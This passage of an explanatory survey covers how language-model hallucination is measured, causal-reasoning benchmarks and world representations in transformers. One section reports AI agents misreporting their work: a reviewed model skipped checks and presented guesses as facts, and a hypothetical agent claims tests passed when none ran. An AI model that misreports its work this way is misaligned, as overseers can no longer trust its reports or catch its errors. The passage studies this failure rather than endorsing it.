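SimpleQA provides a partial check because people wrote its questions. In 2025 OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The formula above gives it a hallucination rate of 33%. The older o4-mini, which abstained on 1%, had a rate of about 99%. The later *Nature* figures for GPT-5-mini give a rate of 25%. If the two names refer to the same model, differences in how testers ran it changed its rate by eight points.

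Most people read answers that contain many claims, and tests of single facts do not cover these. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long text into individual facts and calculates the share that a reference source supports. On its own, this measure favours short replies. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore added a measure of how much the reader learns. If a reply has S supported facts and N unsupported ones, and the reader wants K facts, then

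precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reader wants 40 facts about aspirin. A reply with four facts, all correct, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.18. A reply with 36 correct facts and four false ones has a precision and recall of 0.9, so it scores 0.9. Whether the second reply is better in practice depends on what the false facts are, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong founding date for a drug company.

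Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long reply. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, a reply with 30 claims has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one false claim.

Other tests supply documents and check whether the model's work departs from them. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 private tasks from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. The tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice, and three models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria. Work that contains a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every criterion. This rule suits legal work, where one invented ruling can ruin an otherwise sound argument. But a few false statements spread over many tasks could produce a low score, so the score does not measure how much of the text is false.

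### OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra

Developers also publish results from their own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, tracked this figure across archived copies of the announcement. Times are in US Eastern Time.

| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
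|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It described the changes as fixes meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. But noise of a few points is large compared with a rate of 4.2%. The older Sol hallucinated about three times as often as Astra by the original figures, and nearly five times as often by the figures that briefly replaced them.

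Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not state the number of test items. That number is needed to judge whether the change could be due to chance. For a measured rate of 4.2%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points with 200 items, 1.2 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 5,000. A fall to 2% could easily be due to chance with 200 items, but not with 5,000. Both models' rates fell together and later returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results than like chance.

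Such changes don't necessarily indicate manipulation. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He would like companies to explain what they changed whenever they revise a figure. Even a stable figure would be hard to interpret without more detail about the test. Astra's 4.2% and Gemini 4's 4% may not be comparable, because OpenAI could have used easier questions or divided the errors by a different total.

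### Invented citations in courts and journals

Outside tests, people usually count only the fabrications that somebody catches, and the best-known examples come from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings that deal with AI-invented material had passed 500 cases by November 2025. The number of affected filings must be higher, since the database misses inventions that nobody noticed. Researchers can't calculate a rate from it either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have drafted with AI.

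Scientific papers allow a rough estimate, because anyone can check all the papers from one conference. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had confirmed invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference, or about 1%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 56.7% of citations that Naboulsi's post-trained models fabricated, because Naboulsi counted citations in raw model output, while GPTZero counted published papers. Many of those papers may have had no AI-written references, and their authors had a chance to remove false ones.

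Checking that a reference exists catches only the crudest errors. In a recent exercise, experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model cited literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated how new its variations on existing work were. Such a check would miss both faults. Even so, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model.

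### Agents that misreport their work

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and then report what they have done. These reports can also contain fabrications. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises a review of 886 sessions from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described the review in the model's system card. The review found six recurring patterns of failure. Among other things, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

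Missing knowledge does not explain a false claim to have checked something. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault and run the tests, and the agent reports that every test passes when it has run none. The agent does not have to recall an obscure fact to report correctly, because the record of its actions already shows that no test ran. A high score on AA-Omniscience is therefore little protection against this kind of fabrication. But this kind is easier to detect than a false historical date, since a simple program can search the agent's log for the command that runs the tests.

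Guesses are harder to catch. If the agent reports that a particular setting caused the fault, the programmer may be able to tell from the log that it read the relevant file, but not whether it confirmed the cause. To check, the programmer would have to repeat part of the investigation. The patterns in the review describe how the model fails but not how often, so they cannot be combined with benchmark scores into an overall rate.

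Models also make false claims about their input and the tools they have. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers these "input hallucinations" separately from false claims about the world. For example, a model might describe a file that the user forgot to attach, or claim to have used a tool it doesn't have, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had used a calculator. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that the file or tool is missing, and better recall of facts would not help with that.

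### Why a model has no single rate

Even on AA-Omniscience, the ranking of models depends on the subject. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. A model's fabrication rate also changes with the instructions, the tools available and the formula used to calculate it. A hospital or law firm choosing a model would learn more by testing models on a few hundred of its own questions, with the search tools its staff would use, and counting the right, wrong and declined answers separately.

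### Why readers believe wrong answers

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether the reader believes it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did.

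The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, with expressions of doubt where the model was unsure. This brought people's estimates closer to the model's confidence and helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some of the information readers need is therefore in the model but missing from its usual prose.

The Belgian trial would probably make the woman in the aspirin example trust the answer more, because it adds length and specific numbers to an otherwise correct account. An admission of doubt would help her only if the model had lower confidence in the trial than in aspirin's effect on platelets. If a model repeats an error with full confidence, matching the wording to that confidence would make the false statement sound more certain.

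## Testing whether causal answers are recalled or worked out

A correct answer about what would happen if the woman's father stopped his aspirin could come from reasoning about platelets or from recalling a patient leaflet. To tell which, researchers need questions that don't already appear in any text but whose answers they can calculate. Many build these questions from structural causal models, a framework associated mainly with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

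### A barometer and a storm

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which sets its value from its causes. Random inputs stand for everything the model leaves out. Here is a small example:

- Air pressure is low with probability 0.3 and otherwise high.
- The barometer reading equals the air pressure.
- U is a random number between 0 and 1. At low pressure there is a storm if U is below 0.8, and at high pressure there is a storm if U is below 0.1.

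Storms therefore follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. The barometer does not appear in the equation for storms.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about such a system. Association is about what one variable reveals about another. A low reading means that the pressure is low, so

P(storm | reading = low) = 0.8

Intervention is about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. Suppose a child opens the barometer and forces the needle to "low". The notation do(reading = low) means replacing the barometer's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. The pressure is still low with probability 0.3, so

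P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

This is the chance of a storm on any day, because moving the needle does nothing to the weather.

A counterfactual is about a particular case whose outcome is already known. Suppose the reading was low yesterday and there was a storm. Would there have been a storm if the pressure had been high? The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden input from what happened. A storm at low pressure means that U was below 0.8.
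2. Intervention: set the pressure to high and keep U as it was.
3. Prediction: at high pressure there is a storm only if U is below 0.1. For a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, the probability is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

The answer is slightly above the usual 0.1 for a high-pressure day, because yesterday's storm is weak evidence that U was small. If someone had instead forced the needle to "high", the storm would certainly still have come, since neither the pressure nor U would have changed.

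Each level requires more information than the one before. If the needle were instead a control that set the pressure in a sealed chamber, records of readings and storms would look the same as before, but forcing the needle low would make the probability of a storm 0.8. No one could tell from any number of these records which system produced them. Experiments cannot always settle counterfactuals either. If storms at low and high pressure depended on two separate random numbers, every experiment would give the same results as before, but the answer to the counterfactual would be 0.1 instead of 0.125.

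### Renaming the variables and changing the structure

Plenty of text explains that tampering with a barometer does not cause a storm, so a model that answers the barometer question correctly may only be repeating what it has read. One remedy is to rename the variables. If the pressure becomes "blick", the barometer "zorp" and the storm "fenn", the calculation still gives 0.31, but sentences about barometers no longer help the model.

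Another remedy is to keep the familiar words but change what causes what, as in the sealed chamber. The correct answer is then 0.8, and a model that repeats the usual lesson about barometers gets it wrong. This separates recall from derivation better than renaming does, because the two lead to different answers, whereas a model might fail a renamed question because the wording is strange.

Renaming does not always prevent recall either. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests of QwQ-32B, a model trained to think before answering, on renamed versions of BlocksWorld, a classic planning puzzle. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names. It did worst when the new names suggested reversible actions, such as "plant" and "harvest", or together suggested another subject, such as legal proceedings. When the new names were random strings, the model recognised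 the puzzle and needed about 2,000 tokens of thinking instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Misleading names may therefore be a harder test than meaningless ones.

A model can also pass without recalling the answer or reasoning about causes. In the barometer example, storms follow low readings more often than high ones (0.8 against 0.1). A model that just compares these numbers will wrongly conclude that forcing the needle low makes a storm more likely. The same comparison gives the right answer whenever nothing else influences both variables, so a model that relies on it will score well on a benchmark with few cases like the barometer.

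### The causal parrots argument

Language models often answer questions about interventions correctly, even though Pearl's levels seem to imply that a system trained only to predict text could never learn what interventions do. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A scientist can learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains, but anyone can also learn it from Wikipedia, where an author has already written down the conclusion. For a language model, such sentences are ordinary observations about which words go together, but they describe causes, so the model can pick up causal answers from correlations among statements.

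The researchers conjecture that models answer a causal question correctly only when their training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such models "causal parrots".

Their own tests used older models. One test gave models chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 such questions correctly, and Meta's OPT answered 4. GPT-4 got all 20 right, though the researchers suspect that it had trained on them. GPT-4 also correctly answered six questions that used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Those six involved chains of only two links, but GPT-4 could hardly have recalled the answers from its training data.

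The argument shows that a correct answer to a familiar causal question is poor evidence of reasoning, and it explains why models repeat causal errors that are common in text. It does not show that models can't reason about causes, although the paper concludes that they "cannot be causal". The researchers acknowledge that proving their conjecture would require tracing the source of each fact in the training text, which they consider infeasible or extremely difficult.

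The reasoning also has two gaps. First, text contains methods as well as facts, including textbook problems with worked solutions, and a model that has learned a method can apply it to new variables. Second, the limit on learning from observation applies only when no causal assumptions are available. A question that states the equations supplies those assumptions, so the model only has to calculate the answer. The argument also leaves out models that learn by acting and observing the results, and theorems that connect reliable behaviour under changing conditions with having a causal model.

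### Tests that depend on knowledge of the world

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did very well on the Tübingen pairs, a test in which a program must identify the cause in each of 108 pairs of variables. Statistical methods work from measurements of the two variables, but the models received only their names. Zečević and colleagues reply that the first pair is altitude and temperature, which encyclopaedias cover. They also doubt the value of other pairs, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. The result shows that models are a useful source of first guesses about causes, but it can't show that they worked out the answers.

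One way to limit recall is to ask about events after a model's training. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes level-1 causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the weights or the prompt, from level-2 reasoning, which deduces new causal knowledge. Its test, CausalProbe 2024, is built from texts published after 1 January 2024, whereas the training data of the four models tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023. Each question gives some background and asks for a cause or an effect.

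All four models did much worse than on older tests of the same kind. On the hard version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70%, and the smaller LLaMA 2 got about half right. The researchers conclude that the models were capable only of level-1 reasoning. But the researchers also added misleading causal claims to the hard questions, so the lower scores may partly reflect the added difficulty. A model that scores nearly 70% on events it has never read about is also doing more than reciting facts about them, although general knowledge may often be enough to pick the likely answer.

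*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) made a more controlled comparison between sentences from medical abstracts in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and similar sentences from abstracts published later. Seven models with up to 12 billion weights classified each sentence as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. For the six models trained on the Pile, accuracy on its sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points from accuracy on the later ones.

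The researchers conclude that the models lacked structured representations of causes, and that more exposure would not have helped. The evidence for this is weak. The six models scored between 17.5% and 25.1% on a task where guessing would give 25%, so they had no skill for exposure to improve. Models also rarely memorise a sentence that appears only once in training. Finally, the task was to classify what a sentence claims, which a person can do without knowing whether the claim is true or reasoning about its consequences.

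### From correlations to causes

Other tests remove the need for outside knowledge by putting all the necessary information in the question. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of about 208,000 such questions. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model has to decide whether a proposed causal relationship must hold.

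Suppose A and B are independent but both correlate with C, and no other variables exist. Only A → C ← B fits, so it is valid to infer that A directly causes C. Suppose instead that all three correlate, but A and C become independent once B is known. Then A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C all fit. A directly causes B only in the first, so inferring that it does is invalid.

None of the 17 models in the original study did much better than chance. Training models on the questions produced high scores, but these fell sharply when the researchers changed the wording. On the benchmark's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, a small model called RoBERTa fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed the variables. Since the underlying problems had not changed, the models must have learned patterns in the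 wording.

Models trained to think do much better, even without any training on the questions. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave models a prompt that outlined the PC algorithm, a standard method for this kind of problem. The algorithm connects all the variables, removes the connections that the independence statements rule out, and then works out the direction of as many of the rest as it can. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3, compared with 29.1 for GPT-4 in earlier tests and 20.4 for random guessing. When the researchers divided the method into four prompts and passed the result of each to the next, o3-mini reached 83.8 and DeepSeek-R1 79.8.

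The near-random performance of 2023 has therefore not persisted. But the prompt told the models which method to use, so the test measured whether they could carry it out, not whether they would have thought of it. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar left testing robustness to later work. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had used similar step-by-step prompts with five models and found that the improvement held after renaming and paraphrasing. Following an explicit procedure apparently protects a model from the changes in wording that caused the fine-tuned models to fail.

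### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues also introduced in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal structure and some probabilities, turns them into a short story and computes the answer to a yes-or-no question. In one story, the probability of the alarm ringing is 42% for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for those who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-3.5 originally got 52.2% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 62.0%.

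Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of them right with thinking on. It did about as well on the original questions that contradict common sense (95.2%) and on those with invented words (94.1%), which were the weak point of earlier models.

The researchers still doubt that this is causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many small decision rules, on superficial features of the questions. These included the length of the text, which of the first two probabilities was larger, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly. For questions about the average effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gave the correct answer.

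They also deleted the description of the causal structure, which the formal method requires. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers think the models most likely picked up CLadder's patterns in training, because copies of it are widely available online.

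Their results by type of question complicate this explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the ten types.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no thinking | GPT-5.5, thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Two causes with a shared effect | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
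| Counterfactual with no element of chance | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The questions about two causes with a shared effect have the simplest pattern. The answer is always no if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if it is whether one does not affect the other. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions easy, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% of them right. On counterfactuals with no element of chance, the shortcuts did not help the random forest, but both models got over 93% right with thinking on. The shortcuts that the researchers identified therefore do not account for the models' successes, though the models may have learned subtler patterns, since small language models reached similar overall scores after training on 16,000 CLadder questions.

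The deletion experiments are also weaker evidence against causal reasoning than they seem. Someone who reads about smoking, tar and cancer can guess the missing causal structure. Where nothing confounds the comparison, as in the coffee story, comparing the two probabilities is the right method. The small drop in accuracy mainly shows that CLadder questions rarely require the stated structure, so CLadder is a weak test of whether models can use one.

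Clarke and colleagues found a worse failure on *CounterBench* (2025), another set of counterfactual questions, which uses abstract variable names. Every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and thinking did not help. The random forest scored 79.1%. They conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems. That may be right, but it is strange that GPT-5.5 answered 94% of one set of counterfactuals correctly and did no better than chance on another. Partial understanding would normally lift a score above chance. The models may have consistently interpreted the questions differently from the benchmark's designers, and only a close look at their wrong answers could settle this.

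CLadder and Corr2Cause share a further limitation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests provide all the information needed and measure only whether a model can make the inference. The woman asking about aspirin provides almost none of the information needed. To advise her, a model must also recognise that it should ask whether her father has a bleeding ulcer.

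### Invented names and misleading likenesses

Yu and Zhou (2026) report in *Caliper* that models still do considerably worse on causal questions when the variables are renamed. They replaced the variables in CLadder with symbols, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. Accuracy on intervention questions fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points in five small models and 6.7 points in nine large ones. The large models lost 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 points on e-CARE, two tests of everyday causal knowledge. Yu and Zhou see little evidence that the models reason causally without the familiar words.

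The larger losses are weak evidence for that conclusion. Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in CRASS and e-CARE with a placeholder such as X₁. Nobody can say what would have happened if a man had dropped X₁ unless they know whether X₁ is a vase or a pillow, so a perfect reasoner would lose points too. CLadder questions contain the information needed to answer them, but the replacement garbled some of them. The coffee story ended with "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?", although X₂ had not appeared before.

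The 14 models in the main comparison also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which could reason before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. This result and GPT-5.5's equal scores on familiar and invented words suggest that the weakness mostly affects models that answer without reasoning first.

Models still make mistakes when familiar material suggests the wrong answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares well-known riddles with lookalikes that call for a literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. A model that has read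 a great deal about barometers could make the same kind of mistake with the sealed chamber, although the study tested riddles and not causal questions.

### Counterfactuals with a hidden value

Many tests of counterfactual reasoning omit abduction, the step that sets counterfactuals apart from interventions. If a question gives the value of U along with everything else, the model only has to change one input and recalculate. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, therefore wrote questions about short computer programs with a hidden value. In one program, r is a whole number from 2 to 8, and the output depends on r and an input x:

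- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, the output is x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, the output is r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, the output is r − x.

Suppose the program received x = 20 and returned 23, and the model has to work out what it would have returned for x = 10 in the same run. The output of 23 is possible only if r was 3, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In the intervention version, the question gives r = 3 from the start. Some programs are harder because several hidden values fit the output, and the model has to give every possible answer. The answers are certain because a computer can run the programs, and a model can't have memorised them because the programs are newly generated.

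OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did 25–40% worse on the counterfactual versions than on the intervention versions. With thinking models such as o4-mini, the intervention scores were nearly perfect, so they could run the programs in their heads and mainly struggled to work backwards to the hidden value. Some models listed a few possible values, and others simply assumed one, such as r = 3, because the problem looked too complicated. (The researchers also count it as a failure when a model tries every value in turn, but that is a valid form of abduction if the model completes the list.)

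Models could learn the missing step. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on programs containing only if-else rules like those above, then tested it on other kinds of programs. The table shows how often it gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Program | Before training | After imitating a stronger model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else rules, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
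| Longer if-else rules | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved the model's answers to word problems about parties and fundraisers with an unstated fee, whereas imitation did not. The gain on loops was small in absolute terms. After reinforcement learning, the model's plan was usually sound, and many of the remaining errors were in the calculations. These gains are hard to explain if models only repeat causal facts from their training, because the trained model did better on causal structures that its new training had not included.

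The two leading models in this experiment date from the first half of 2025, so the gap between interventions and counterfactuals may have narrowed since. GPT-5.5's score of 94% on CLadder's counterfactual questions does not show that the gap has narrowed, because those questions contain no hidden random value to infer.

### Whether it matters where causal knowledge comes from

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a language model's fluent causal explanations are only statistical. A person who comes home to a wet lawn infers that it rained, whereas a model writes "it rained" because similar sentences follow similar descriptions in its training text. In their view, telling a model to think step by step helps because it prompts a style of writing that usually accompanies correct solutions. The models appear to infer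 causes, but they do not test their explanations against the world.

This is a fair warning about unchecked explanations, but it doesn't settle how a model reaches its answers. Floridi and colleagues themselves note that whether a process looks random depends on how one describes it. Their example is a man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss lands heads. His clothes seem random to strangers, but anyone who sees the coin can predict them. Similarly, a system that predicts the next token could reach its prediction by working through a problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers could change the answer by replacing its internal representation of Texas, so at least some predictions depend on intermediate steps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that if reasoning models became as reliable as causal reasoners, a lack of causal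 reasoning might no longer explain their remaining shortcomings.

People also learn most of their causal knowledge from testimony. Few have measured the temperature at different altitudes, and few who take aspirin have studied platelets. Zečević and colleagues concede that a model that recalls the effect of altitude on temperature behaves much like a human. Under their definition, a system is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it learned that answer. Learning a causal fact from text therefore shouldn't count against a model. The important test is whether the model can use the fact in a case that the text did not cover.

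For the aspirin conversation, an examiner could invent a drug that blocks the same platelet enzyme but releases it after twelve hours. If the father stopped taking this drug, its effect would be gone within a day. A model that replies "about a week" is repeating what it has read about aspirin, whose effect lasts until the body has made new platelets. The examiner could then describe a patient on ordinary aspirin who replaces all his platelets in three days, so the effect should fade in three days instead of ten. One right answer could be a guess, but a long run of them, as the drug, the patient and the names all change, would be hard to explain by recall.

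## Correct predictions without a correct model of the world

A model that works out its answers could be using a representation of the whole system, or a collection of rules that happens to cover the cases tested. It is hard to tell which a language model is using, because nobody has a complete description of the world behind its training text. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on data from worlds they could describe completely, such as a board game, a street map and a solar system.

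### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, one for each square played. The training data contained no boards, rules or information about which squares were neighbours.

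After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games could not explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one square per board, while similar probes of an untrained network misclassified about 26%. These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work when trained to classify discs as "mine" or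 "yours" instead of black or white, because the network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li's team changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have produced 2.68 errors. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have learned its responses to those boards from past games, so this is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from a representation of the board.

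### Valid directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan based on taxi ride records. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as N or SW. The researchers generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with street distances randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

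For new pairs of start and destination, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes recovered the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of examples.

The researchers argue that a high rate of legal moves proves little. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A column is legal until it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. Detecting such a program requires looking more than one move ahead, which they did with two measures:

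- Compression measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination.
- Distinction measures whether the model identifies continuations that are valid after one route but not after another that leads to a different situation.

The researchers also tested the models with detours, replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The table shows the results. A perfect model would score 1 on both measures and always produce valid routes.

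| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, detours at 10% of turns | Valid, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Finally, the researchers drew the map implied by thousands of routes from the random-walk model. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

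The variety of the training data made a large difference in both the taxi and the Othello experiments. When Vafa and colleagues tested Li's Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after detours. A network trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately under detours. Expert players and efficient drivers avoid most of the positions they could reach, so their records contain little information about what is possible there.

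### The map inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. When the taxi was at a given intersection, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time, and this held for 99.6% of intersections. For 89% of legal moves, a probe could identify the intersection the move led to. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. Edits with randomly chosen intersections produced that turn only 8% of the time.

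The model also had a separate "goal compass", which represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The model's errors came mainly from representing the taxi's position incorrectly. The vectors for different intersections overlap because thousands of them share a small part of the activation space. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the impossible map.

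Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised success in the 75% detour test from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, but many failures remained, either because the repair was crude or because the model has other faults. The original verdict holds for the two models trained on shortest paths, which lacked a good map. They represented only 13% and 17% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model by the same standard. The random-walk model had a good map but did not always use it correctly.

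### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law of gravitation explained those shapes and also applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer likewise goes from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. They trained one with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

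To find out whether the model had learned more than orbits, the researchers measured its inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to infer from a few examples. The test is easiest to explain with Othello:

1. Assign each board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, which are lists of moves.
3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other lists of moves.
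4. Repeat with 100 sets of labels, and compare the predictions.

If the network relies on the board, two orders of play that produce the same position should get the same label. Different positions should often get different ones. The two measures are

R = P(same prediction, given the same position)

D = 1 − P(same prediction, given different positions)

A network that gives every list the same label scores perfectly on R but zero on D. With scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not given the first transformer the expected bias.

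The same paper contains evidence that learning the game helped in other ways. When the researchers trained networks to predict which colour had more discs, previous training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. Random labels may be an unusually harsh test because they depend on the exact position, while most useful questions depend on only part of it. In another experiment, networks that had learned to predict the whole board often produced boards with some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real board. The researchers describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves.

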